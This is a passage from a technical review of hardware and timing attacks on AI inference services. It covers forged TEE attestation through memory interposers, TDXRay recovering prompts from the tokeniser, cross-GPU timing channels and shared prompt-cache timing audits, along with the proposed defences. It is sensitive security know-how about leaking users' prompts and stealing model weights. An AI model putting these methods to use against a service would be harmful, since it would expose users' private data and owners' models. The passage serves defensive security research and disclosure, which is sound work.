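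The missing link does less harm when the processor's report is genuine. That report shows that the virtual machine is running trusted software, which requests a report from the GPU attached to that machine. An operator who can forge the processor's report can replace this software with a version that fetches a GPU report from anywhere.

The team tried this with dstack, a tool for running applications in protected virtual machines. Two applications, one for programming notebooks and one a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection. The operator of such a chatbot could read all of a user's prompts, while the user would believe the operator could not.

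A model owner could lose more. If the owner sends the weights' decryption key to any machine whose reports pass verification, an operator could use the same false reports to get the key and copy the model at full speed. The researchers did not demonstrate this theft.

Binding each GPU report to a virtual machine would make the deception harder, since the operator would need a real GPU in its protected mode. The data would still be unsafe, because the operator would control the virtual machine, which handles the weights and prompts before encrypting them for the GPU. Customers therefore first need a trustworthy report from the processor.

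### The chipmakers' replies

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It pointed out that an integrity-checking mode on its newer processors gives extra protection against attacks that redirect addresses, as Battering RAM does. That mode would not stop passive recording of ciphertext. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a short notice on the third attack, left the company's position unchanged and listed three generations of Xeon processors to which the research applied.

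In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. In a later statement to Goodin, the company distinguished attacks on a running server from attacks on memory after it has lost power, which SEV-SNP can help to prevent.

Both companies had stated the exclusion before the attacks became public, Intel in a 2021 publication and AMD in a table in its technical paper. The exclusion also reflects an engineering problem. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fully protecting memory against physical attack would significantly raise the cost of owning a server, and that the company was looking for a better balance.

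Nvidia told Goodin that it knew of the research and that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to GPUs. This is a little circular, since the researchers had learned to forge TDX attestation. Nvidia promised more details after publication, but it does not appear to have provided them or announced a fix for the unbound reports.

This leaves a gap between the companies' threat models. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model includes attackers with physical access who intercept the PCIe link or move GPUs between machines. It excludes only more sophisticated attacks, such as opening the chip package. But a protected GPU depends on the confidential virtual machine, which Intel and AMD do not promise to protect from someone with an interposer.

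Customers may not realise from companies' public statements that TEE protections exclude physical attacks. Goodin found that Nvidia claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Microsoft's marketing pages discussed TEEs at length without mentioning the exclusion, and Meta repeated an industry group's claim that the technology protects against people with physical access. He counted more than a dozen other organisations whose assurances he considered confusing, misleading or false.

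Some of these cases are less clear. Goodin notes that several of the organisations describe the limits correctly elsewhere. Meta told him that extra protections in WhatsApp would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from AMD's hardware. He quotes Anthropic as writing that an enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". The phrase closely resembles the requirement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise from RAND's security levels, so it may describe what a TEE should provide rather than what current ones provide.

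Flashbots, which works on blockchain infrastructure, argues that the physical-access gap barely matters to a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, because the company has a contract, trusts the provider's security and can sue if something goes wrong. This is probably right for most business data. But vendors often sell TEEs as a way to avoid having to trust the provider, and a lawsuit would not make a stolen model secret again. Goodin adds that a government might order a provider to attack its own customers, in which case the contract would be of little use.

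### Checking who owns the machine

Three months before WireTap, Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) warned in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that customers cannot learn from attestation who operates the server. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a machine is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". Most fixes proposed since then try to establish who runs the server or where it is, and leave the memory encryption unchanged.

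Sakurai compares several ways to check which company a server belongs to. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, a company signs a certificate for each of its servers containing the processor's unique identity number, and the customer checks that this number matches the one in the attestation report. Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, does the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds about five milliseconds to a check. AMD already offers cloud providers attestation keys that identify the provider.

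*Proof of Cloud* (2025), from Rezabek's group, proposes linking the virtual machine to a separate security chip (a TPM) in the provider's server. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Members may have to inspect a machine in person before adding it, and a majority must approve.

These checks should stop an attacker who buys a server, extracts its key at home and pretends to be a well-known cloud company. They protect much less against the company's own staff. Sakurai excludes attackers who can touch the organisation's machines and relies on the organisation's physical security to stop them. If a technician extracted the key from an approved server, forged reports would carry that server's approved identity number, and TEE Anchor would accept them until the company noticed and revoked the certificate.

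Developers can also change their software so that its data never repeats. TEE.fail suggests adding a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data before the processor encrypts them. This doubles the memory the data takes up, which is practical for a few keys but hardly for everything in a terabyte of memory. The method also requires changes to each program that handles secrets, including Intel's attestation software, which customers cannot rewrite.

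### Memory inside the accelerator package

All three attacks target DDR memory, which comes on standard modules that plug into slots. Manufacturers made these modules easy for a technician to remove because memory fails and customers want to upgrade it. The interposer fits between the module and the slot, where it has access to every signal that passes between them.

An AI accelerator's high-bandwidth memory has no such slot, because very dense wiring inside the sealed package connects it to the processor. An attacker would have to open the package to reach that wiring, and Gu and colleagues warn that doing so is highly likely to destroy the chip. Nvidia's threat model excludes this kind of attack.

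A successful attacker would gain more than with DDR, because weights and prompts are unencrypted in GPU memory while the model is running. Anyone who could read the wires would not need to look for repetitions or build a dictionary. No one appears to have published such an interception on a working data-centre accelerator. TEE.fail bypassed GPU protection by forging attestation reports, without reading the GPU's memory. The lack of a published attack is reassuring about technicians with cheap equipment, but less so about an intelligence service that can afford to ruin many chips while it practises.

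Weights pass through the host's memory while loading, and KV caches do when they overflow, so not all data stays inside the package. In a confidential virtual machine, this data is encrypted on the DDR modules and the processor holds the key, but an attacker with a forged attestation can have the data sent to a machine where encryption is switched off.

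## Experiments with software on the same machine

An attacker has to open a server to attach an interposer, but a program running on the server can pick up signals with the case closed. Programs that cannot read each other's data still share the processor's caches, the memory controller and the links between chips. When one program uses a shared component heavily, others wait slightly longer for it, and they can time the delay.

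### How one program notices another

A processor cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that holds copies of recently used data. It is separate from a language-model service's prompt cache. *Spill The Beans* (2025), a paper on processor caches, treats timing attacks on KV caches as a distinct class. Delays in a processor cache last well under a millionth of a second, so attackers normally measure them from the same machine.

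Reading from main memory takes roughly ten times as long as reading from the cache, and the processors in these experiments move data between the two in 64-byte lines. In a toy example, a program looks up one word in a table that the attacker can also read. The attacker clears the table from the cache, waits for the lookup, and then measures how long each line takes to read.

| Cache line | Words in the line | Read time in processor cycles |
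|---|---|---|
| 1 | bank, bread | 310 |
| 2 | clinic, coffee | 305 |
| 3 | lawyer, loan | 35 |
| 4 | school, ship | 312 |

The third line is fast to read because the program has just brought it into the cache. The word must be "lawyer" or "loan", but the attacker can't tell which because both are in the same line.

Attackers who share no data with the target can fill the cache with their own data and later check which parts another program has pushed out. The memory controller, which handles reads and writes to main memory, gives a coarser signal. A delay there shows that another program is using memory, but not what it is reading.

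These delays reveal a secret only if the secret affects which data a program uses, or how much. Some older AES software leaks its key this way because it looks up values in tables at positions that depend on the key.

### Early results on model design and local chatbots

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) used processor caches to work out the architecture of image classifiers. It assumed that the attacker could run a program on the same processor chip as the model. Software for multiplying large matrices splits them into blocks that fit in the cache. The attacker could count these blocks, calculate the size of each matrix and infer the size of each layer.

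The method reduced the possible layer designs of the VGG-16 network from over 5.4 trillion to 16. For the modules of ResNet-50, it reduced more than $6 \times 10^{46}$ possibilities to 512. It did not recover any weights. The models ran on CPUs with publicly available mathematical software, whereas large language models do most of their calculations on GPUs, so the result matters mainly as the first demonstration that a model's cache use can reveal its design to another program on the same machine.

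In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) recovered text from language models running on personal computers. Before a model can process a token, it looks up the token's list of numbers in a large table, usually on the host processor even when a GPU does the rest. A spy program without special privileges could detect which rows the model had used. The recovered answers differed from the originals by 5.2 percent on average, and the recovered prompts by 17.3 percent. Prompts were harder to recover because the model processes their tokens together, which scrambles the order.

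The spy program had to share the model file's memory with the victim, usually by opening the same file. Such sharing is plausible for a malicious app on a laptop but unlikely between two cloud customers. Yan and colleagues note that most cloud providers have switched off the feature that merges identical memory pages from different customers.

### TDXRay: observing a protected virtual machine

Intel TDX prevents the host from reading a virtual machine's memory, but the host still decides when the machine runs and which physical memory it uses. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) measured how much an administrator could learn by using that control. It assumes the administrator controls the host's kernel and hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) but has no physical access. All three generations of Intel server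 processor tested were vulnerable.

The host can temporarily block a virtual machine from using a page, a 4-kilobyte section of memory. Providers need this function for tasks such as moving a running machine to another server. When the virtual machine next tries to use a blocked page, the processor pauses it and passes the page's address to the host. By blocking pages repeatedly, an administrator obtains an ordered list of the pages the machine has used.

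To see which part of a page the virtual machine had used, the team timed their own reads of the protected addresses. These reads returned no useful data. On one processor, a read took about 350 cycles if the virtual machine had not recently used that cache line, and over 150 cycles more if the virtual machine had read it. Unlike in the toy example, a slow read indicates that the line was used, because the processor has to clear the virtual machine's copy first.

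The team first tested the method on a version of AES that researchers use as a benchmark because it is known to leak. The method succeeded in 97.7 to 100 percent of 1,000 runs, depending on how they measured the cache. The experiment recovered only part of the key's first byte, although the paper's abstract describes this as recovering the secret key.

### Reading prompts as the server splits them into tokens

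The second target was the tokeniser, which converts a prompt into token numbers. It stores its vocabulary in thousands of short lists and uses a public formula to choose which list to search for each piece of text. In the paper's example, the formula sends "Hello" to a list that starts with "PAINT" and then "Hello", so the tokeniser reads both entries and stops. An administrator who knows where the entries are in memory can infer the word from those two reads.

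The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. Companies that adapt a public model usually keep its vocabulary, so encrypting the weights doesn't stop the attack. A completely private vocabulary would stop the attack in its present form. Protecting the GPU doesn't help because tokenising happens on the host processor.

Before reading other people's prompts, the attacker has to locate each vocabulary entry by sending prompts to the service. For Llama 3.2, this took about six hours and slowed the service roughly tenfold, which an attentive customer might notice. The attacker has to repeat this step only when the service restarts.

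After that, observing a prompt once was enough. The team tested 500 one-sentence questions and 500 invented customer profiles on two small models, each with about a billion weights. They scored each recovered question $P'$ against the original $P$ with

$$1 - \frac{d(P,P')}{\max(|P|,|P'|)},$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other and $|P|$ is the length of $P$. Four wrong characters in a 50-character question would give a score of 92 percent.

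| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of recovered questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Profiles with complete credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The tokeniser looks up many overlapping fragments, so the raw output for the questions contained the prompt mixed in with many other fragments. The team used another language model, GPT-5 nano, to pick out the original question. They skipped this step for the profiles and counted a detail only if it appeared exactly in the raw output. Observation was fast enough that a user would not notice it, with tokenising taking an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama's questions and 346 milliseconds for Gemma's.

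These figures come from a virtual machine with one processor core that handled only the team's prompts. A busy service may tokenise several customers' prompts at once on different cores, which could mix their traces. The experiments don't show how well the attack would work there. The team also assumed that the attacker had already found the vocabulary, although a separate test of that stage was almost perfectly accurate.

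### Who has to fix the leak

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a short security notice, attributes the leak to "architecturally permitted observation" of shared hardware. Intel says developers can prevent the leak inside the protected virtual machine by following its advice on side channels. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) places the techniques outside SEV-SNP's threat model and gives developers similar advice. The experiments tested only Intel's hardware, and the specific methods depend on Intel features.

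Intel is right that software can close this leak, and Hornetz and colleagues propose a way to do it. But the advice is hard to apply to a whole AI service, where any program that handles a prompt might look up data based on the prompt's contents. Independent security reviews may also miss such problems. When Google reviewed version 1.5 of Intel's TDX software, it acknowledged the risk of attacks that reveal memory access patterns but excluded them from the review.

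The proposed fix stores the vocabulary in a data-oblivious map, a structure whose lookups all produce indistinguishable patterns of memory accesses. The simplest version would read the entire table every time and keep only the entry it needs. More efficient versions avoid reading everything, but in the team's tests a lookup still took 52 to 369 times as long as an ordinary one. Each lookup took only microseconds, however, so a thousand of them would add a few thousandths of a second to a request. For short prompts, running the model takes far longer.

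The team measured this overhead on a desktop processor and did not report repeating the attack against the new tokeniser. They expect converting the answer back into text to leak in a similar way, though they did not attack that step. A service would therefore have to protect both conversions.

Hornetz and colleagues also suggest monitoring from inside the virtual machine for unusual numbers of page faults, and letting customers disable the host's ability to block pages. Intel could redesign the cache so that the host's reads no longer disturb the virtual machine's copies. The team tested none of these measures, and the last would require new processors. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) write on the project's website that they informed Intel, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies of their findings in November 2025.

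### A neighbour on another GPU

An ordinary cloud customer does not control the host, but may run a program on the same machine as someone else's model. On a server with several GPUs, each customer can have a separate GPU with its own memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program on one GPU could still detect a language model on another.

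The program had no special privileges and never contacted the model. It repeatedly read its own data from the host's memory and timed each read. The model also kept part of its data in host memory, which is common when a model does not fit on the GPU. Requests from both GPUs passed through the same memory controller.

The delay depended more on how many different pages the other GPU used than on how much data it moved. At 4 gigabytes per second, writing across a large region lengthened the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while writing to a small region at the same speed had little effect. Song and colleagues attribute this to address translation. Before a GPU can use host memory, a separate unit must look up the physical location of each page. Using more pages requires more lookups, which compete for the same memory.

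The effect disappeared when the team switched translation off and returned when they switched it back on. This supports their explanation, but they could not observe the lookups directly and could run this test on only one of their three machines.

A real language model produced a much weaker signal. On one machine, it added about 6 nanoseconds to a baseline read time of 872, so the attacker had to combine many readings over each half-second. The attacker then detected nine of the ten requests reserved for testing. On another machine, where the signal was stronger, the team estimated the length of each answer from how long the delay lasted.

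They measured these estimates with a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of the values themselves. They calibrated the attack on one run of the model and tested it on fresh runs:

| Test | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Answer length, three larger models | Attack completed on 6 of 9 fresh runs |
| Answer length on runs where it could separate the requests | Correlation of 0.95 or higher |
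| Answer length when the model could stop naturally | Correlation of 0.71 to 0.80 |
| Refusals, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights | Partly successful on 2 of 3 runs, with balanced accuracy of 65% and 82% |
| Refusals, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights | No success in 3 runs |
| Refusals, Mistral with 7 billion weights | No success in 3 runs |
| Activity of a model served with vLLM and LMCache | No better than guessing in four set-ups |

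The attack that detects refusals did best on a very small Qwen model, with a balanced accuracy of 95.5 percent over 44 prompts, where guessing would score 50 percent. It failed on Mistral because that model answered forbidden questions at full length instead of refusing briefly.

The attack failed on answer length when the program could not tell where one request ended and the next began. The attacker's baseline drifted, so the program sometimes merged several answers or split one into pieces. It also failed when requests overlapped or came within a second of each other, as they would on a busy service. Even on successful runs, a rough measure of memory activity was usually just as good at sorting answers into short, medium and long. Song and colleagues do not claim that their method is better.

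The negative result with vLLM and LMCache is the most relevant to large hosted models. These programs moved the KV cache into host memory, much as Ozeri and colleagues describe, but kept the weights on the GPU. Even with 48 requests at once, the attacker couldn't tell whether the model was active. The team suspects that the transfers were too brief or too small on average to detect, since their synthetic tests showed little leakage below about 2 gigabytes per second. They treat that threshold as only a rough guide because it comes from a single series of measurements.

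The attack also requires other programs to keep the host's memory busy. The attacker can create this load, but doing so uses a noticeable amount of resources. The signal crossed between separate processes, containers and user accounts, but the study did not test separate virtual machines, which many cloud providers use to isolate their customers. Virtual machines on the same host share a memory controller, so the signal might also cross between them, but the same success rates may not hold.

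Two cooperating programs could use the delays to send messages at 20 bits per second with few errors. That would transfer a 256-bit key in about 13 seconds, but the sending program would need to have the key already.

### Which observer each defence stops

A dedicated host is a physical server that a provider reserves for one customer. It removes other customers' programs but not the provider's administrators.

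| Experiment | Access the attacker needs | Effect of giving the victim the whole machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cache Telepathy | A program on the same processor chip | Stops attacks by other customers |
| Gao and colleagues | A program on the same computer that shares the model file's memory | Does not stop a malicious program the victim installs |
| TDXRay | Control of the host's kernel and hypervisor | Does not stop the provider's administrators |
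| Song and colleagues | A rented GPU whose host-memory traffic uses the same controller | Stops attacks by other customers |

Companies that run the largest models usually fill whole servers, as Jain and colleagues observed, so they get the protection of a dedicated host without paying extra. A small company that rents one GPU on a shared server has more reason to consider a dedicated host, especially if it keeps part of its model in host memory.

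Partitioning, a cheaper alternative, gives each customer a separate share of the hardware. In Song and colleagues' experiment, a model using the same memory controller as the attacker delayed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, while one using a different controller delayed them by 0.3 nanoseconds. A provider could therefore place customers on different controllers in a server with several processors, although the team did not measure the cost. Providers can also divide the processor's cache, so that one customer's data never pushes out another's.

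Partitions need testing, however, because customers may still share some hardware. Song and colleagues cite a 2026 attack on the cache partitioning in Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which divides one accelerator among several customers. (They also cite GPU Rowhammer, which corrupts memory and is not a side channel.)

Partitioning the cache would not stop TDXRay, because the administrator could still block pages and record which ones the virtual machine used. To protect their secrets from the administrator, customers need software, including a tokeniser, whose memory accesses do not depend on those secrets. Attestation could help them check that a service uses such a tokeniser, provided the service publishes the code.

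Software can also disguise the activity that an attacker observes from a neighbouring GPU. When Song and colleagues made their synthetic workload use a constant 256 megabytes of host memory regardless of its secret, the attacker's balanced accuracy fell from 96 percent to 47 percent, even after retraining. The padding continuously uses memory bandwidth, and the team has not measured how much it would slow a real language model.

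## Timing audits of shared prompt caches

An attacker must run a program on the victim's machine to time a shared processor cache or memory controller. A shared prompt cache is easier to reach, because anyone with an account can send requests over the internet and time the replies. Researchers at Stanford tested 17 commercial services in 2024 and found that seven shared a cache among all their customers.

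### Why a familiar opening gets a faster reply

In most language models, the key and value for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin with the same 3,000 tokens therefore produce identical keys and values for those tokens, even if the prompts end differently. If the server has kept those from the first prompt, it can load them and process only the new part of the second. Changing the first word of a prompt changes the keys and values for everything after it, so the server has to process the whole prompt again.

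Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, a proposed defence against cache timing, treat the time to first token as a fixed delay plus a cost for each token the server has to process. For a prompt of $L$ tokens whose first $m$ are already in the cache, this gives roughly

$$T \approx a + b(L - m).$$

Suppose that $a$ is 100 milliseconds and $b$ is 0.1 milliseconds. A new 5,000-token prompt then takes 600 milliseconds, but only 125 milliseconds if its first 4,750 tokens are in the cache. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101*, caching on the company's service reduces the delay by up to 80 percent for prompts longer than 10,000 tokens.

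A fast reply shows only that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening, not who sent it or how it continued. A cache hit requires that both customers share a cache and that their prompts match from the first token. The match must usually reach a minimum length, which OpenAI sets at 1,024 tokens for its recent models. The new request must also reach a server that still holds the entry. The biggest restriction is that a hit only confirms text the tester already suspected. That could still reveal whether a law firm has been drafting a document about a particular client, if the rest of the opening is a known template.

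### Separating hits from misses

Network delay blurs the difference in response time between cache hits and misses, because the response to a hit can arrive later than the response to a miss if it crosses a congested link. In an invented example, a tester sends five prompts that the service has never seen and five that begin with text another account has just sent.

| Prompts | Time to first token, in milliseconds | Average |
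|---|---|---|
| New | 398, 412, 430, 455, 520 | 443 |
| Same opening as the other account's | 318, 345, 365, 402, 650 | 416 |

The averages differ by only 27 milliseconds because one reply in the second group took 650 milliseconds. Without that reply, the second group's average would be about 358 milliseconds.

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is less sensitive to a single extreme value. For every time $t$, it compares the share of each group that had arrived by then, and takes the largest difference:

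$$D = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{repeated}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t) \right].$$

After 365 milliseconds, three of the five repeated prompts had received a reply and none of the new ones had, so $D$ is 0.6. To check whether this could be luck, the tester can calculate how often dividing the same ten times at random would produce such a gap. Of the 252 ways to split them into two groups of five, 45 (18 percent) give a gap of at least 0.6 in the same direction, so the tester can't conclude anything. With 250 measurements in each group, the probability of the same gap arising by chance would be below $10^{-40}$.

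A tester can collect many timing measurements because they control both accounts and can invent a new prompt each time. An attacker who wants to know whether a stranger sent one particular text can't repeat the measurement in the same way. The attacker's first request puts the text in the cache, so a fast reply to the next one may not mean the stranger sent it. The attacker could wait for the entry to expire, but by then the stranger's entry has probably expired too.

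### Seventeen services tested

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used this test on commercial services in September and October 2024. (This is a different Gu from the one whose team analysed Nvidia's GPU protection.) They controlled both the victim's and the attacker's accounts. The victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters between 1 and 25 times. The attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent and a different ending. For comparison, the team timed prompts of entirely new random letters. The chance that two such random prompts share even their first 15 tokens is less than $10^{-25}$, so a cache hit almost certainly came from the victim's prompt.

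Each test used 250 timings of prompts intended to hit the cache and 250 of prompts intended to miss it, collected in random order. The team first tested whether a service cached a user's own repeated prompt, and then whether it did so when only the opening of the prompt matched. If it did, they tested whether two users in the same organisation shared a cache, and finally whether two unconnected users did.

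The auditors reported caching only if chance alone would produce the result less than once in 100 million tests, and they set a stricter threshold when they tried several versions of a test. They tested 22 models at up to four levels of sharing, so the probability of any false alarm in the whole audit was below one in a million.

The team detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, listed in the table, unrelated customers shared a cache. Average precision measures how reliably the faster replies were the ones intended to hit the cache. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and about 0.5 means guesswork.

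| Provider | Model | Average precision, timed by the customer | Average precision, timed by the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | Not available |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | Not available |
| Azure | text-embedding-3-small | 0.80 | Not available |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
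| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | Not available | 1.00 |

Some services include their own processing time in the reply, often in an undocumented field, and this figure excludes network delay. Using it instead of the time measured by the client made almost no difference at the three providers where the team could compare the two, so network delay was not the main source of error there. Some of the attacker's requests that were meant to hit the cache probably missed because they went to a server that had never seen the victim's prompt. On the OpenAI and Azure embedding models, the victim had to send the prompt 25 times before the test detected sharing, which also suggests that requests were spread over several servers.

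The eighth provider was Anthropic. Its Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini each shared caches among users in the same organisation but not between organisations, as the companies had documented. This match is good evidence that the test works, but the test can miss a cache, so a negative result doesn't prove that a provider had none. DeepSeek's replies included the number of tokens read from its cache, so the team knew that they had produced cache hits, yet they found no difference in timing.

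Average precision stayed fairly high for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more, but fell towards chance as the prompt or the matching part became shorter. A one-line question from another customer would therefore be almost impossible to detect with this method.

The team reported its findings to the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared.

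### What timing revealed about a model's design

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which is useful for search. Some embedding models read in one direction, as chatbots do, while others let every token depend on every other token. In the second kind, changing the end of a text changes the keys and values at the beginning, so the server can't reuse them.

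OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small responded faster when only the opening of a text matched an earlier one. Gu and colleagues checked that the embedding changed with the ending, which ruled out OpenAI returning a stored answer for a similar text. They concluded that the model, if it is a transformer, processes text in one direction, a detail OpenAI had not published.

The returned numbers also differed between cache hits and misses, by about 0.0001 or less. The team suspects that OpenAI stored the cached keys and values at lower precision. Neither finding would help anyone copy the model's weights. Separating customers' caches would not have prevented either finding, because a customer can learn both from their own prompts.

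### A gateway that pools its customers

Providers that separate prompt caches by organisation assume that everyone using an organisation's account trusts one another. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, breaks that assumption. By default it forwards its customers' requests under its own account, so the provider treats many unrelated customers as one organisation.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether this lets OpenRouter's customers detect each other's prompts. He adapted the Stanford method to one model from each of three providers, using 250 pairs of measurements per test in November and December 2025. The attacker's prompt shared its first 3,891 tokens with the victim's and differed in the last 205. He timed the replies and also recorded the number of cached tokens, which some providers report so that customers can check their bills.

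| Provider | Two accounts, direct connection | Two accounts through OpenRouter | Two accounts through OpenRouter, each with its own provider key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Reported cache hits for 100% of probes | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Average of 386 ms for hits and 428 ms for misses | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Reported cache hits for 4.8% of probes | No sharing detected |

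The Groq result is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on timing. Groq's own count showed that one OpenRouter customer's request had used results from another customer's request. Timing alone would have missed this, since the timing difference did not reach Fahey's threshold. The difference at Fireworks did reach it, and the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was about $4 \times 10^{-15}$.

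The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. Fahey counted reported tokens as proof of sharing only if they appeared in more than half the probes, and for OpenAI they appeared in only 12 of 250 (4.8 percent). But two prompts of random letters should never match by accident, so even 12 hits suggest that some requests shared a cache. The rate may be low because OpenAI usually sent the two customers' requests to different machines.

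Oddly, in a direct test of Groq with one account, the known hits took longer than the misses, 766 milliseconds against 460, yet the paper's results table lists this as detection by timing. The paper's stated range of probabilities for the direct tests also omits one of the values in its table. These problems don't change the main conclusion, because the omitted value is still far from Fahey's threshold and the contrast between shared and separate keys appears at all three providers.

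Fahey also overstates the evidence when he writes that the Stanford team showed how to reconstruct a cached prompt token by token. The team tried this and failed, and his own experiment only detected prompts he had written himself. He first contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see his code, but did not reply after he gave it access. The paper doesn't report a fix.

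### Reconstructing a prompt one token at a time

An attacker who knows how a prompt begins could try to extend it by testing possible next tokens, keeping whichever one produces a cache hit, and repeating. This would make long secrets far easier to guess. If each of five unknown tokens has 100 plausible values, there are $100^5$, or ten billion, possible combinations, but an attacker who can confirm each token separately needs at most 500 guesses.

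Gu and colleagues could not recover prompts token by token on real services. One extra cached token saves so little time that they couldn't detect it reliably, and a single wrong token makes every later guess fail. They thought an attack might be more practical when the prompt follows a known template with a few blanks for personal details.

Other researchers have been much more successful in the laboratory. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collected the published success rates of three attacks. Yan and Zhang repeated two of them, along with a newer attack, OptiLeak, on models with 1.8, 8 and 14 billion weights.

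| Attack | Published result | Success in Yan and Zhang's tests, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| PromptPeek | 95% for whole prompts, with 148 to 306 requests per token | Not tested |
| EarlyBird | 89%, with about 113 requests per token | 6.2%, 33.4%, 92.4% |
| InputSnatch | 43% to 100% across 13 areas of law | 0%, 34.2%, 59.4% |
| OptiLeak | Not in Chu and colleagues' list | 67.6%, 81.8%, 68.8% |

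The percentages are not comparable between rows. In Yan and Zhang's tests, EarlyBird only had to find one token among 467 candidates, while InputSnatch had to find the right pair from 500 names and 500 medical conditions. OptiLeak could make up to 10,000 guesses per token. It also uses a different signal, the order of the server's replies. The attacker sends many guesses at once. The server in these tests ran the open-source program SGLang and handled requests with the longest match in its cache first, so the order of the replies revealed the correct guess, even on the smallest model.

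The two attacks that rely on delay worked much better on larger models, because each token takes longer to process and a cache hit saves more time. Gu and colleagues found no such pattern on a commercial service, perhaps because their matches were so long that a hit was easy to detect on any model.

All these attacks assume that victim and attacker share a cache and that the attacker knows the text before the secret. Yan and Zhang also let the attacker push old entries out of the cache with unrelated requests in order to repeat a measurement. Gu and colleagues criticised the original EarlyBird experiments on similar grounds, saying that the attack ran locally without network delay, used knowledge of the likely prompts, cleared the cache on command and needed over 200 measurements per token. (Chu and colleagues' figure is about half that.) Gu and colleagues considered such attacks unlikely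 to threaten real users at present. That seems right for attacks by a stranger on a large commercial service, but less so for attacks within a company that runs its own server with one cache for all its departments.

The way a service matches prompts also affects the attack. SGLang stores its cache as a tree, and a match can end at almost any token, which suits guessing one token at a time. On OpenAI's recent models, a match can end only at certain boundaries, such as the end of a message. An attacker would have to guess all the unknown text up to the next boundary to get a hit, which in the example above means up to ten billion guesses instead of 500. OpenAI presents these boundaries as a way to control costs, but they probably hinder reconstruction more than a little extra network delay would.

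### Separate caches and their cost

The simplest defence is to give every customer a separate cache. An attacker then can't get a hit from another customer's prompt, however many measurements they take. vLLM operators can achieve the same effect with a cache salt, an extra value that the program mixes into the label of each cache entry. Yan and Zhang explain that requests with different salts never match, even if their text is identical.

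The cost depends on how often different customers send the same opening. Gu and colleagues thought it would be small, because unrelated people rarely write long identical passages. Chu and colleagues measured the overlap in three public collections of prompts:

| Collection | Reuse within one user's prompts | Reuse between users |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT V3 | 7.06% | 25.49% |
| Multiturn Chat | 31.47% | 9.45% |
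| Prompt Multitasks | 0% | 63.10% |

These results contradict the Stanford team's assumption in two cases out of three. Much of the overlap probably comes from standard instructions that many prompts share, rather than from what people typed. In Chu and colleagues' tests, separate caches lengthened the time to first token by 2 to 9 percent on a model with 13 billion weights and by 8 to 39 percent on one with 70 billion.

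Giving each organisation its own cache requires less computation than giving each user one. A company that builds a chatbot on a hosted model usually puts the same long instructions at the start of every conversation, and all its users can share the cached results. However, those users can then also test for one another's prompts, at least if they can control the text sent to the model closely enough.

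### Sharing only what looks harmless

Chu and colleagues propose a compromise called SafeKV. It keeps each new piece of cached text private to the user who sent it while a background process checks the text for personal information. The process first applies fixed rules to find patterns such as email addresses, then runs a small language model on the text. If the small model's result is uncertain, the main model checks the text along with the earlier conversation. Only text that passes becomes available to other users.

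SafeKV recovers much of the speed lost by keeping caches separate. In conversations with a model of 235 billion weights, separate caches lengthened the time to first token by 50 percent, and SafeKV lengthened it by 12 percent. On the larger DeepSeek-R1, the increases were 118 and 34 percent. When every prompt began with the same instructions of about 8,000 tokens, sharing only those instructions was simpler and slightly faster than SafeKV.

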